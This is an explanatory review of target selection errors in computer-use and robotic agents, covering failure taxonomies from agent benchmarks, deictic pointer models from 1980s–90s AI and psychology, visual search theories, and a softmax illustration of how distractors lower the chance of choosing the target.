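# Target selection errors in computer-use and robotic agents

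## What a target selection error is

A target selection error occurs when an AI agent acts on the wrong object even though the right one was available. *CONCLICK* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invoice screen with two buttons, "Review details" and "Pay now". The user asks the agent to review the details, but the agent clicks "Pay now", which may send an unwanted payment. Robots make this error too. When Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) scattered extra objects around simulated robot arms in *Distracted Robot*, one arm that was supposed to move a spoon grasped a screwdriver instead.

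In both cases, the target (the object or interface element the instruction calls for) was present. The screwdriver and the "Pay now" button are distractors, which are other things the agent could act on instead.

### How the two kinds of agent act

A computer-use agent operates software by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. At each step, the model receives the user's instruction, a short history of recent screenshots and actions, and the current screenshot, and outputs one action. Ordinary software then carries out the action and takes a new screenshot for the next step.

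The model inside the loop is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. It works on tokens, which are small units of input or output. A text token is a word or part of a word, and an image token is a small patch of the image, which the model turns into a list of numbers. The model also outputs clicks as text, typically as a command with two numbers for the horizontal and vertical position on the screen.

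Attention uses learned weights to set how much each token takes from every other token. For a given token, the network computes a score s for each of the others and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The weight on token j is exp(s_j) divided by the sum of exp(s_k) over all tokens k, so a score two points higher than another gives roughly seven times the weight. The token then takes in a mixture of the others in those proportions. This happens in many successive layers, each with several parallel sets of weights. Training has to produce the link between the word "details" and the image patches that show the "Review details" button, because nobody writes a rule for it. Linking words in an instruction to a particular thing in the image or scene is called grounding.

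A vision-language-action model (VLA) applies the same approach to robots, taking camera images and an instruction and producing robot movements. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs. Some VLAs, such as Google DeepMind's RT-2, divide movements into discrete steps and predict them as tokens, much as a language model predicts words. Others, such as Physical Intelligence's π0, attach a separate network for movement to the VLM. According to *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), π0's successor, π0.5, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action chunk, a short sequence of arm movements. It then plans the next chunk from the current camera images.

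Computer-use and robotic agents don't have to name their targets. A click is a pair of coordinates and an action chunk is a series of gripper movements, so an observer must infer which object the agent chose from where the action ended up or from what the model wrote beforehand. The need to infer the target causes much of the confusion in the research literature.

### Where an action can go wrong

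An agent can fail at several points between reading an instruction and completing it, and the choice of target is only one of them.

| Stage | Invoice or spoon example | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan | The agent sets out to settle the invoice instead of reading it | The written reasoning names a wrong next step |
| Wrong target (target selection error) | The agent wants the details but picks "Pay now"; the gripper closes on the screwdriver | The reasoning names a distractor, or the gripper first closes on one |
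| Right target, missed position (localization error) | The agent picks "Review details" but clicks just beside it | The reasoning names the target and the click lands outside it |
| Failed grasp | The gripper reaches the spoon and does not hold it | The gripper arrives at the target but never secures it |
| Right target, changed screen | The page shifts after the screenshot, and the click hits whatever has moved into the spot | The screen at the moment of the click differs from the screenshot |

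The same click on "Pay now" can belong in several of these rows, depending on the agent's reasoning. If the agent reasoned that the next step was to settle the invoice, the plan was wrong and the click carried it out correctly. If it meant to open the details and named "Pay now" as the way to do so, it chose the wrong target. If it named "Review details" but clicked slightly to one side and hit the neighbouring "Pay now" button, the payment still goes through, but the mistake is a localization error.

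Choi and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has to add a transition effect to a presentation slide. Two of its attempts have the same written comment, to click the Slide Transition icon on the right, but they click at different points, (1888, 438) and (1614, 489), and only one hits the icon. A third attempt aims for the Slide menu, which is the wrong target. Both failures are clicks in the wrong place, and the comments make it possible to tell them apart.

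To sort such cases, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, had annotators compare the agent's stated intention with the screenshots before and after a step, then trace the failure back to the earliest step that introduced a new error. The annotators reviewed 204 failed runs on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Before any discussion, two annotators agreed on the broad category in 94.6% of cases and on the finer type in 85.8%. However, they were checking proposals from an automatic debugger, which may have made them agree more often. Automatic judges did far worse. The best of them matched the human category in 61.1% of the 144 runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This is a reason to treat failure counts from language-model judges, including those of Choi and colleagues, as rough.

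Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of which target the agent intended. It is model output, like the click, and a sentence that names the right button doesn't prove that the sentence led to the click. Some models output only coordinates, so the click's location is the only evidence.

Researchers mostly have to infer a robot's target from its movement. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues record where the gripper first closes, which shows which object the arm went for even if the grasp fails. Rasouli and colleagues split failures into not reaching the target, not grasping it, and failing after the grasp. Their first category includes much besides wrong choices, such as an arm colliding with something on the way or passing over the right can without reaching for it.

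Errors caused by a changed screen should have their own row because the agent may have chosen correctly from what it could see. The *CUADebug* taxonomy classifies timing failures and unexpected dialogs as environment problems rather than agent errors. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also separates misclicks from cases where the interface is not ready.

### What researchers mean by "grounding error"

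The term "grounding error" means choosing the wrong target in some studies and nearly the opposite in others.

Choi and colleagues apply the label only when the model named the correct target in its reasoning but its click missed. If the model named something else, they classify the failure as misreading the screen or misunderstanding the task. *Fara-1.5* (2026) makes the same distinction, requiring a correctly identified target for a grounding error and counting the choice of a wrong product or person as a selection error. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes the typical case as a click that narrowly misses the target and lands in the dead space beside it. *OSReward* (2026) classifies inaccurate coordinates for a correct element as "action errors".

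Other work uses the term much more broadly. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *CUADebug* apply it to both wrong coordinates and wrong controls. The meaning has even changed between versions of one system. *Agent S* (2024) describes an agent that kept clicking "Activity" in the corner of the screen instead of a magic-wand icon, and calls this a grounding error. In its successor, *Agent S2* (2025), a grounding failure means inaccurate coordinates for the description that another part of the system supplied.

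*Read More, Think More* (2026) uses a third definition, counting an action as a grounding error when the browser-control software raises an exception, for instance because the element is hidden or does not exist. The click on "Pay now" would not count under this definition, since the button exists and works.

These differences can change what a study appears to find. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (2024) tested a two-part agent in which a planner describes an element in words and a second model, UGround, turns the description into coordinates. Planning errors dominated, and the most frequent was a good description of the wrong element. Under the wider definition, many of those would have been grounding errors. *AgentVQA* (2026) attributes 78% of the wrong answers it analysed from Gemini 3.1 Pro on web tasks to grounding, in the broad sense of difficulty locating the correct element.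 The two results aren't directly comparable because they measure different things, though the definition can't explain the whole gap, since the models and tasks also differ.

A few taxonomies come closer to isolating the choice of target. *EgoUseBench* (2026) has a category called "linking", for cases where the webpage item that the agent selected conflicts with the current request. *AndroidFlux* (2026) separates direction errors from execution errors, though its direction errors take in wrong screens and abandoned routes along with wrong targets. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, go further and use three labels:

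- "Incorrect UI Element", for the wrong button or menu item when the correct one was available (64 cases)
- "Grounding Failure", for a correct action with imprecise execution (105 cases)
- "Wrong Target", for work on the wrong file, cell range, column or slide (40 cases)

Agents recover from some of these errors more often than others. When Bu and colleagues had agents take over after a mistake, the agents finished the task in 43.1% of cases with a wrong interface element, 35.2% with imprecise execution, and 12.7% with the wrong file, column or slide. These categories can be hard to tell apart. In one of their examples of an incorrect element, an agent trying to set double line spacing keeps clicking adjacent buttons, which could equally be imprecise execution.

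From here on, "target selection error" means any action directed at a distractor while the target was available, whether the distractor is a button, a file or a screwdriver. "Localization error" means that the agent chose the right target but its click or gripper missed. "Grounding" still means linking words to things, and "grounding error" appears only in the sense used in a named study.

### The object intended, attended to and acted on

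In a single action, the object the user meant, the one the model attends to, and the one the agent acts on can differ.

An instruction does not always specify which target the user meant. Zhou and colleagues discuss requests such as "click this button" on a screen with several buttons. The agent can tell from the request that the user wants a click, but not on which button. If it picks the wrong one, it may be at fault for guessing, but that is a different fault from passing over a target the user clearly named.

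Researchers can measure what a model attends to by taking the tokens that name an object, reading off their attention weights over the image patches, and seeing which region gets the most. This is attention only in the technical sense, and a large weight on a region does not mean the model has decided to act there. Results so far are mixed. In *CONCLICK*, Zhang and colleagues looked at wrong clicks by the model Qwen3-VL-8B and found that its attention scores did not consistently favour the target over the distractor, so at least some of those failures were already visible in the attention. With the robot policy π0.5, attention from the object's name followed the object to its new position, but the arm mostly went to where the object had been in the training demonstrations, so a test of attention alone would have missed these errors.

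The object acted on is the easiest of the three to record and the only one that has consequences. The word "intention" can mislead here, because Fang and colleagues use it to describe movement. Their intention rate counts a trial as correct if the gripper comes within a small radius of the right object at any moment, so an arm that passed close to that object on its way to something else would be counted as correct.

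### What a single score hides

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks that an agent completes. Dong and colleagues point out that this figure doesn't show whether a failure came from a wrong plan, a wrong click, or a fault in the benchmark. They re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, because either the checker had rejected a valid result or the task was impossible.

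Fang and colleagues show that a robot's success rate alone does not show where its failures occur. Their fine-tuned version of π0 completed 30.4% of tasks on average, but it grasped the correct object in 54.4% of trials and came close to it in 84.5%. Even allowing for the lenient measure of closeness, most failures came after the arm had found the right object. On tasks that combined distractors with a need for common sense, the arm came close to the right object in only 38.9% of trials, so the choice of target was plainly a large part of the problem. The success rate was low in both settings and did not reflect this difference.

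A successful result can also hide a target error. Rasouli and colleagues observed that clutter may lead a robot to reach for the wrong objects before it grasps the right one. If the robot finishes within the allowed number of steps, the trial still counts as a success. When the objects are a spoon and a screwdriver, the error wastes a little time, but an agent that clicks "Pay now" before going back to open the details has already made the payment.

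Tests of clicking alone have a similar limitation. Their usual measure, click accuracy, is the share of clicks that fall inside the target's region, and every miss scores zero wherever it lands. *CONCLICK* therefore adds the element error rate, the share of all predicted clicks that land on an interface element other than the target. On one benchmark, a model with higher click accuracy than another also hit wrong elements more often. The element error rate still records only where clicks land, so it includes some clicks that were meant for the target but landed on a neighbouring element.

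## How deictic models explain acting on the wrong object

A click or gripper movement specifies only a location, so an earlier step has to link that location to the object the user asked for. In the 1980s and 1990s, several researchers in AI and psychology built their accounts of action around this link, which they called deictic, from the Greek word for pointing. They held that an agent points at an object with its eyes, hand or attention before acting on it. If the agent points at the wrong object, it acts on the wrong object even when it executes the action well.

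### The bee that is chasing me

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that plays a video game in which a penguin fights off bees. The program uses descriptions such as "the bee chasing me", which stand for whichever bee fits at the moment. This is a deictic representation, which identifies a thing by its present relation to the agent. *Situated Activity*, a set of course notes on this style of programming, gives further examples, such as "the block I'm pushing" and "the corridor I'm running along". A conventional program would give every bee a permanent label, such as bee-14, and record where each one is. With the deictic approach, one rule about running away from "the bee chasing me" covers every bee, and the program needs no full model of its world.

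A drawback of a description like "the bee chasing me" is that it refers to different bees at different moments, so the program has to keep track of which bee it refers to. Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997), in *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, illustrate this with a short stretch of computer memory. Cell 0000 holds the name "the bee chasing me". Cell 0001 holds a pointer, which is the address where that bee's details begin. Bee A's weight, speed and number of stripes start at address 0011, and bee B's start at 1000. When bee B overtakes bee A, the program changes cell 0001 from 0011 to 1000, and every later look-up returns bee B's details. Without a pointer, the program would have to copy all of bee B's details over bee A's.

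The same arrangement makes mistakes hard to notice. If the program fails to update cell 0001, only one address is wrong, so the program reads accurate values for bee A's weight and speed but flees from the wrong bee. If that address leads to an unused part of memory, the program still reads whatever is there and acts on it.

Ballard and colleagues argue that gaze serves the same function in people as cell 0001. People move their eyes roughly three times a second, and the brain takes in details from wherever they land. To grasp an object, a person usually looks at it and then moves the hand to the point of gaze. Ballard and colleagues informally call this strategy "do-it-where-I'm-looking". Attention can point to an object in a similar way while the eyes stay still.

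In a robot version, a human operator points and the robot arm reaches in that direction. The operator then shapes a hand for the grasp, and the robot closes its own fingers to match. The same grasping routine works on a spatula, a mug or a doorknob, so only the operator's pointing determines which object the robot grasps.

By one count, a program that catalogued every possible arrangement of 20 blocks would need 43 billion relationships. Copying a tower of any height takes only three pointers: one for the current place in the original, one for the place in the copy, and one for the block in use. Using fewer pointers also makes a task easier to learn by trial and error. The search for a working program could grow as (MV)^s, where M is the number of pointers, V is the number of basic routines for looking and handling, and s is the number of steps. Doubling the number of pointers in a seven-step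 program would therefore multiply the search by 2^7, or 128.

### Picking up the green block

The standard example comes from Whitehead and Ballard's *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991). A simulated robot has to pick up a green block that has another block on top of it. It learns a seven-step program through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and receiving rewards for success. "Fixate" means to point the gaze at something. The last column below lists the consequences of a misplaced gaze, which are inferred rather than observed.

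| Step | What it binds | If the gaze lands in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixate (Green) | Gaze to the green block | Step 2 finds the top of the wrong stack |
| 2. Fixate (Top-of-where-I'm-looking) | Gaze to the block on top of that stack | Step 3 lifts a block that was not in the way |
| 3. Pickup | Nothing new; acts at the point of gaze | |
| 4. Fixate (Somewhere-on-the-table) | Gaze to a free place on the table | If it lands on the green block, step 5 covers that block again |
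| 5. Putdown | Nothing new; acts at the point of gaze | |
| 6. Fixate (Green) | Gaze to the green block again | Step 7 lifts a distractor |
| 7. Pickup | Nothing new; acts at the point of gaze | |

Steps 3 and 7 are the same command, Pickup, which acts on whatever is at the centre of the gaze and takes no colour or name as an argument. It lifts the obstacle in step 3 and the target in step 7 only because the gaze has moved.

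An error can also surface several steps after its cause. Suppose the gaze drifts to the neighbouring stack at step 2. The robot moves a block from that stack to the table, looks for green again, finds the right block, and reaches for it while it is still covered. An observer who saw only the end would record a failed grasp, although the gaze went wrong five steps earlier. If there were two green blocks, the robot could uncover one and then reach for the other, because nothing ensures that the block it finds at step 6 is the one it found at step 1.

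Ballard and colleagues also sketch how a system could direct its gaze to an object in a camera image. At each point, the system takes 81 measurements of colour and pattern, using nine filters at three scales in three colour channels. To find a yellow block, it stores the measurements from one yellow block, compares them with those at every other point, and moves its gaze to the best match. When the task is to copy a pattern of blocks, a yellow block in the pattern would also match very well, so the system has to search only the area that holds the spare blocks. If it searched the wrong area, it would still move its gaze to the best match there. It would also move its gaze to some other object if no yellow block were present, unless it required a minimum quality of match.

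### What people do when they copy blocks

Ballard and colleagues tested whether people work this way by recording their eye movements as they copied a pattern of coloured blocks. The screen showed the pattern (the model), a supply of blocks, and a workspace for the copy. The only instruction was to work as quickly as possible. Someone who memorised two blocks at a time could have finished with four looks at the model, but some people looked as many as 18 times.

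In the most common sequence, people looked at the model, picked up a block, looked at the model again, and put the block down. The first look seems to have supplied the block's colour and the second its position. This sequence took about three seconds per block. People who remembered the colour could skip the first look and take 2.5 seconds, those who remembered the position could skip the second and take 2 seconds, and those who remembered both needed only 1.5 seconds. Yet all seven participants used the slowest sequence most often, and used the fastest mostly for the last block or two. The same pattern appeared with real blocks and with as many as 20 people.

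The experimenters conclude that holding something in memory takes people more effort than looking again. Two variations support this. When they moved the model and the copy 70 degrees apart, so that looking back took more effort, looks at the model fell from 1.3 to 1.0 per block. When all the blocks were one colour and people could remember whole shapes, looks fell to 0.7 per block. The second result is also evidence against the idea that people look back only because their eyes are free while the hand moves.

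In another experiment, with three participants, the computer sometimes changed the colour of an uncopied block while the person's eyes were moving towards the model. When the change affected the next block to copy, participants looked at the model for only about 50 milliseconds longer than usual if they hadn't yet picked up a block, but 129 milliseconds longer if they had. This suggests that people kept the colour in mind only once they needed it. Most of the time they didn't consciously notice the change. They found a neighbouring block that matched the one in their hand and carried on. When the experimenters later asked how many blocks had changed colour, the most common answer was one, while the most common true number was seven.

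Someone who stores so little has little to compare the scene with, and can easily miss that a target has changed. Even so, people reportedly completed the copying task perfectly when they could keep looking at the model. The experiments therefore show how people use pointing, but don't measure how often it leads them to the wrong block.

### Two critics and a reply

In a commentary published in the same issue as Ballard and colleagues' article, the psychologist Sally Bogacz objected to their reading of the timings. She argued that pointing should be fast if it simplifies the work, but the strategy that used the least memory took twice as long as the one that used the most. She suggested that people looked back often because the task was new and they were monitoring it carefully, and she asked for learning curves to help decide between the explanations. She also denied that pointing requires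 a body, arguing that a brain in a vat could use the same strategies, although its pointers would refer to nothing.

Julie Epelboim argued that copying meaningless patterns is unlike most everyday tasks. An average three-year-old can assemble a simple toy truck without looking at the picture, and practice removes much of the need to look. In her own experiment, people tapped sequences of two, four or six targets on a table, ten times each. With practice they scanned the table less, but they still looked at every target just before they tapped it. They did this even when there were only two targets to remember, which a wish to save memory can't explain. Epelboim thought the eyes were guiding the hand in detail, since people could not tap the targets with their eyes closed even after they had learned the layout.

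Ballard and colleagues agreed that their account left out learning, and they reported another study in which people repeatedly built the same object from toy bars, screws and wheels. The number of looks at the model fell by a factor of almost four between the first and eighth attempts, much as both critics had predicted, but people still looked more than once per part. By the twenty-fifth attempt they could work from memory. Ballard and colleagues replied to Bogacz that pointing is faster than a strategy that requires memorising the model, and that it is useful precisely when a task is unfamiliar. They also accepted that eye movements guide the hand as well as reducing how much people must remember.

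The critics were right about practice, which limits what the copying experiments show about memory in general. Epelboim's tapping experiment is more informative about wrong targets. Her participants knew where the targets were but still looked before each tap, so pointing with the eyes and acting stayed linked even when this no longer saved any memory.

### When different situations look the same

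An agent that perceives the world through one or two pointers sees only what they point to. Different situations can then produce the same internal representation, which Whitehead and Ballard called perceptual aliasing. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can see only forwards. Whether it should back up depends on whether a battery charger is behind it, but its view ahead is the same either way.

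The green-block program has this problem too. When the robot is looking at a blue block, it should pick the block up if it is on top of the green one, but look for green if it has already moved the blue block to the table. A robot that can't tell these situations apart may pick up the block it has just put down. Whitehead and Ballard dealt with this by adding a second pointer, which they called attention, to the existing gaze pointer. The robot's whole view of the world was then 20 bits, which encoded a few general facts, such as whether anything in the scene was green, and the colour, shape and stack height of whatever the two pointers were on.

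Finney, Gardiol and Oates (2013), in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, tested whether pointers help an agent learn this task. (The work predates 2013, since the companion technical report is from 2002.) They compared two deictic schemes with one that gave every block an arbitrary name and let the agent perceive all the blocks. They tested each scheme in a small simulated world and in a larger one with an extra distractor block.

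| | Focused deictic | Wide deictic | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent perceives | Details of the block in focus, and whether the other marker is next to it | Colour and adjacent markers for every marked block | Colour and location of every block, and which block is under it |
| Possible observations | 512 | 4,096 | About 10 billion, or 3 trillion with the extra block |
| Available actions | 12 | 12 | 5, or 6 with the extra block |

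Finney and colleagues expected the deictic agents to do better, especially with the extra block, because their observations stayed the same size. But with neural networks, the deictic agents had no clear advantage in the small world and fell well behind in the larger one. The researchers then tried a method that builds a decision tree and picks out the useful parts of the agent's history. The deictic agents learned faster at first, but never did the task as well as the fully informed agent had with a neural network. The fully informed agent made no progress with the tree.

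Exploration caused part of the trouble. The agents took a random action about one time in ten to discover better strategies. That action might move a deictic agent's focus, so that the next pick-up applied to a different block. The researchers ruled out two simpler explanations: that the deictic agents needed a longer sequence of actions (nine against four), and that they had more actions to choose from. They then made the pick-up action always take the top block of the stack in focus, and removed the actions that moved markers. With these changes, the deictic agents learned as fast as the fully informed agent in the small world and slightly faster in the larger one, although in general neither kind learned the best possible strategy.

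The other part was aliasing, where different situations look the same to the agent. An agent that looks up from the green block and sees a red one can tell from its last action that the red block is in the way. If it instead shifted its attention from the table to a red block, it can't tell from its history whether that block is still on the green one or already out of the way. Remembering more steps doesn't always solve this. The agent also needs an informative history to learn a good strategy, but its history doesn't become informative until its strategy is good.

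These were small simulations with agents that learned from scratch, so they provide little evidence about systems that already recognise objects well. They show that a compact pointer fails easily when the agent has to learn where to point and what to do at the same time. The gain from the modified pick-up action also suggests a practical remedy, which is to design actions that still work when the pointer is slightly off.

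### Descriptions that fit no single object

In Finney and colleagues' simulation, a command to focus on a colour selects a block of that colour at random. If there were two red blocks and only one was the target, the agent would focus on the wrong one half the time.

*Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling, 2011) describes a system with a stricter rule. The system learns to predict what a robot's actions will do, and when a prediction refers to an object by description, the description must match exactly one object. "The red block on the table" works only if there is exactly one table and exactly one red block on it. If there are two such blocks, or none, the system doesn't apply the prediction that depends on that description.

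This rule catches descriptions that fit several objects or none, but it governs predictions, so it would not by itself stop a robot from acting. It also assumes that the agent perceives everything correctly, which Pasula and colleagues call "ultimately indefensible". If the camera misses the second red block, the description seems to fit just one object and passes the test. A description can also fit only one object and still pick out the wrong one, for instance if the user asked for the blue block.

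In the simulation, the robot can also end up with the wrong object even when the command refers to the right one. When the gripper tries to pick up a block from the middle of a stack, it usually lifts the top block instead. No test of the description would prevent this error, because it comes from how the gripper interacts with the stack.

People often get by with descriptions that fit several things. Agre and Horswill explain in *Lifeworld Analysis* that everyday objects that look alike are usually interchangeable, and that people tend to mark hidden differences in some other way when they matter. Any clean fork will do for dinner. In software, things that look alike are often not interchangeable. A list of files may have an identical "Delete" button beside each name, but each button deletes a different file, so the agent has to pick the right row as well as the right kind of button.

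### Four ways to act on the wrong thing

Ballard and colleagues said little about pointing at the wrong thing. When a commentator, Jordan, distinguished the pointer a person intends from the one the person actually has, Ballard and colleagues replied that the two coincide in natural tasks. In target selection errors, the two may differ.

Raftopoulos and Müller (2002) argue in *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference* that people can pick out an object before they identify it. They cite experiments in which people follow several moving objects among identical distractors. Because the objects all look the same, people must be tracking each one by its position and movement. A pointer can therefore stay on an object without a description, and either the pointer or the description can be wrong while the other is right.

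From these models one can derive four ways for an agent to act on the wrong thing, illustrated here with the invoice screen and the blocks:

- The description is wrong. The user asked for the details, but the agent looks for a way to settle the invoice, and its pointer correctly lands on "Pay now".
- A correct description is bound to the wrong object. The agent looks for the details button, but its pointer lands on "Pay now", much as the robot's gaze might land on the wrong stack.
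- The agent keeps a binding after the world has changed. The pointer was on the right bee until another one took the lead. A computer-use agent that works from an outdated screenshot is in a similar position.
- The agent acts with nothing bound. It issues Pickup before it has pointed at anything that needs lifting, and the action applies to whatever happens to be under its gaze. Perceptual aliasing can cause this, as when the robot mistakes a block on the table for the one it still has to move.

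Each failure calls for a different check. An agent can detect a bad binding by comparing the object under the pointer with the description. This comparison will miss a wrong description, because the object matches it, so the agent has to check the description against the user's instruction. Looking again just before acting can reveal that the world has changed, and requiring a current pointer for every action would stop the agent from acting with nothing bound.

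### Applying the theory to present agents

These studies covered people, simple programs, simulated blocks and one robot arm that a human directed. They did not test VLMs or VLAs, so applying their findings to these models is an interpretation.

The resemblance is closest at the moment of action, because a click, much like Pickup, affects whatever is at the chosen point. The resemblance is weaker inside the model. Pengi's programmers could inspect its pointers, whereas a VLM's attention spreads over many image patches in many layers, and there may be no single value that works like cell 0001. Ballard and colleagues also call attention a pointer, but they mean a process in the human brain, which isn't necessarily equivalent to a VLM's attention. When the target had moved, π0.5's attention and its arm mostly went to different places, so the attention weights were evidently not the pointer that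 steered the arm.

Perceptual aliasing also takes a different form in VLM agents. The block-world robot had trouble because it saw only what its pointers were on, but a VLM receives the whole screenshot. Two identical screens can still call for different clicks, for example when a form looks the same before and after the agent submits it. The agent can then tell them apart only if its history of screenshots and actions shows which one it is on.

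The four failures can be hard to distinguish. When one of the slide-transition clicks that Choi and colleagues describe missed despite a correct written comment, the model might have settled on a different icon (a bad binding) or had the right icon and produced the wrong coordinates (a localization error). To tell these apart, researchers would have to find whatever acts as the pointer inside the model, shift it to another icon, and see whether the click moves with it.

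## Why similar and numerous candidates are confused

An agent can have the right description of its target and still apply it to the wrong object. This is more likely when the other objects, called distractors, resemble the target, and when there are many of them. Psychologists have studied both conditions through visual search, in which a person looks for one item in a display and reports whether it is there. The more each extra item slows the person down, the harder the search. Three theories of what makes a search hard also predict which distractors should cause errors.

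### Features from different objects

*A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) proposed that people register simple features, such as colours and shapes, across the whole scene at once, but need focused attention to join them correctly into objects. Without it, features can combine wrongly, so someone who glimpses a green X and a brown T may report a green T. Treisman and Gelade call this error an illusory conjunction.

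In one of their experiments, six people looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs. Each extra letter added 28.7 milliseconds to the search when the target was there and 67.1 when it was not. Checking letters one by one would produce roughly this pattern, because a person who stops at the target checks (n + 1)/2 of n letters on average but has to check all n if the target is missing. When the target was blue or an S, and so had a feature that none of the same distractors shared, each extra letter added only 3.1 milliseconds. Two people practised the green T search for 1,664 trials and still slowed down with every added letter.

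People could also detect a feature without knowing where it was. In two experiments, Treisman and Gelade briefly showed people 12 coloured letters and asked which of two possible targets had appeared, and where. When people placed the target far from its true position, they still named it correctly 68% and 75% of the time if it had a unique feature. If only its combination of colour and shape was unique, accuracy was 50% and 45%, about what guessing would give.

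The theory therefore predicts confusion when distractors together have all the target's features. For a blue "Save" button, the risky pair is a blue "Cancel" button and a grey "Save" button. The theory doesn't predict which of the two an agent would click, because the misplaced features have no reliable location.

An experiment with letters tested whether distractors slow a search more by resembling the target or by having parts that could combine to form it. In published tables of reading errors, people had confused R with B 61 times and with Q only 6 times. When all the distractors were the same letter, people found an R faster among Qs than among Bs. Adding Ps reversed the order. Each extra letter then added 27.2 milliseconds to the search among Ps and Qs, but 9.7 among Ps and Bs. A P with the tail of a Q makes an R, but neither P nor B has that stroke.

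### Resemblance to the target and among the distractors

In *Visual search and stimulus similarity*, Duncan and Humphreys (1989) argued that search difficulty varies continuously, rejecting the division between searches for single features and searches for combinations of features. A search gets harder as the distractors become more similar to the target and less similar to each other.

In their account, an item gains more weight the more closely it matches an internal description of what the person needs. People can suppress similar distractors together as a group. The Open University's *Non-target effects* gives the example of looking for an L among Ts. Both letters are made of two straight lines, so each T partly matches the description of the L.

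In *Boundary conditions on parallel processing in human vision*, Duncan (1989) tested the theory with plain colour patches, so viewers did not have to combine colour with shape. A target colour could stand out even in a multicoloured display if the colours were easy to tell apart.

On this theory, the distractor most likely to cause an error is the one that best matches the description. Distractors that all look alike cause fewer errors than the same number of varied ones. For example, an agent looking for a blue icon could reject 30 identical grey icons as a group, but it would have more trouble with 30 icons in different shades of blue.

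The letter experiment is hard to explain with a theory based on similarity, but doesn't refute it. One possible explanation is that Ps and Qs differ from each other more than Ps and Bs do, so they should be harder to suppress as a group. Treisman and Gelade anticipated this and had people look for a T among the same Ps and Qs. Each additional letter added only 4.9 milliseconds to the search. However, a T looks so unlike either letter that it might be easy to find in any mixture.

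Other evidence supports similarity as the explanation. In another experiment by Treisman and Gelade, searching for a combination of colour and shape took 55.1 milliseconds per letter when the colours and shapes were hard to distinguish and 20.5 when they were easy to distinguish. Later researchers found combinations that stood out at once when their features were distinct enough, which contradicts the strict version of the 1980 theory. Kristjánsson (2020) describes that theory as still remarkably influential, though researchers have corrected parts of it.

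### Competition with a bias from the task

Desimone and Duncan (1995), in *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention*, explain selection as a competition between objects for the same brain cells. Each visual cell responds to one region of the view, called its receptive field. In the brain areas that recognise objects, receptive fields can span 25 degrees and contain several objects. A colour-sensitive cell there might respond equally to one red object, two yellow ones or three green ones, so its activity alone would not identify what was present. Adding objects to the receptive field reduces the information available about each one.

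A short-term description of the target, which Desimone and Duncan call the attentional template, biases the competition. They review an experiment by Chelazzi and colleagues in which monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then moved their eyes to the matching picture when it appeared beside a distractor. During the wait, cells that preferred the remembered picture were more active. When the two pictures appeared, cells that preferred either one responded at first, but within 200 milliseconds the cells that preferred the distractor went quiet, about 100 milliseconds before the eyes moved.

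A distractor can be selected without closely resembling the target, because the template is only one source of bias. Objects also gain an advantage if they are bright, large, fast-moving, unfamiliar or unique in their surroundings, or if they appear suddenly. Long practice at looking for something also makes it hard to ignore, even when it no longer matters.

| Theory | Distractors most likely to cause an error | What increases the risk |
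|---|---|---|
| Feature integration | Two or more that hold the target's features between them | Too little time, or attention directed elsewhere |
| Similarity | Those that best match the description of the target | Distractors that differ from one another |
| Biased competition | Those that match the description, stand out, are new, or have mattered for a long time | Several objects competing for the same cells |

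### How scores turn into choices

A simple calculation shows how resemblance and number can both reduce the chance of choosing the target. Suppose an agent gives each candidate a score for how well it fits the instruction, then chooses at random with probabilities set by the softmax rule, the same rule that sets attention weights:

P(target) = exp(s_target) / sum of exp(s_j) over all candidates j

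In an example with made-up scores, the target scores 3 and each weak distractor scores 1. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) about 2.7, ten weak distractors total 27.2, and the target's probability is 20.1/(20.1 + 27.2), or 42%. With 100 weak distractors, it falls to 7%. If the only distractor is a near-twin that scores 2.9, the target's probability is 52%. The near-twin contributes exp(2.9), or about 18.2, so it lowers the target's probability as much as about seven weak distractors would.

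The target must score higher than the distractors by a margin that grows with their number. For a 90% chance of selecting the target over n distractors with equal scores, the margin must be the natural logarithm of 9n, which is 4.5 points for ten distractors and 6.8 for 100.

However, a target with a low probability can still be the most likely choice. Against 100 weak distractors, the target has only a 7% chance, but each distractor has less than 1%, so an agent that always took the highest score would choose the target every time. The softmax rule spreads out the probabilities without changing their order. The table below adds a distractor that scores higher than the target, and a temperature setting that divides every score before the softmax. A lower temperature makes the choice less random.

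| Distractors present | Standard softmax | Temperature of 0.5 | Highest score always taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 that score 1 | 42% | 85% | 100% |
| 100 that score 1 | 7% | 35% | 100% |
| 1 that scores 2.9 | 52% | 55% | 100% |
| 1 that scores 3.1 | 48% | 45% | 0% |

*Illustrative chance of choosing a target that scores 3.*

Diluted attention therefore can't explain the errors by itself. Another possible cause is noise, either in the final choice or in the scores. Suppose random noise shifts each score by up to half a point in either direction, with every shift equally likely, and the agent picks the candidate with the highest result. The near-twin then beats the target about 40% of the time. A weak distractor never does, however many there are, because the noise can't close a gap of two points. The number of distractors matters only when the noise is large enough to close the gap between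 their scores and the target's.

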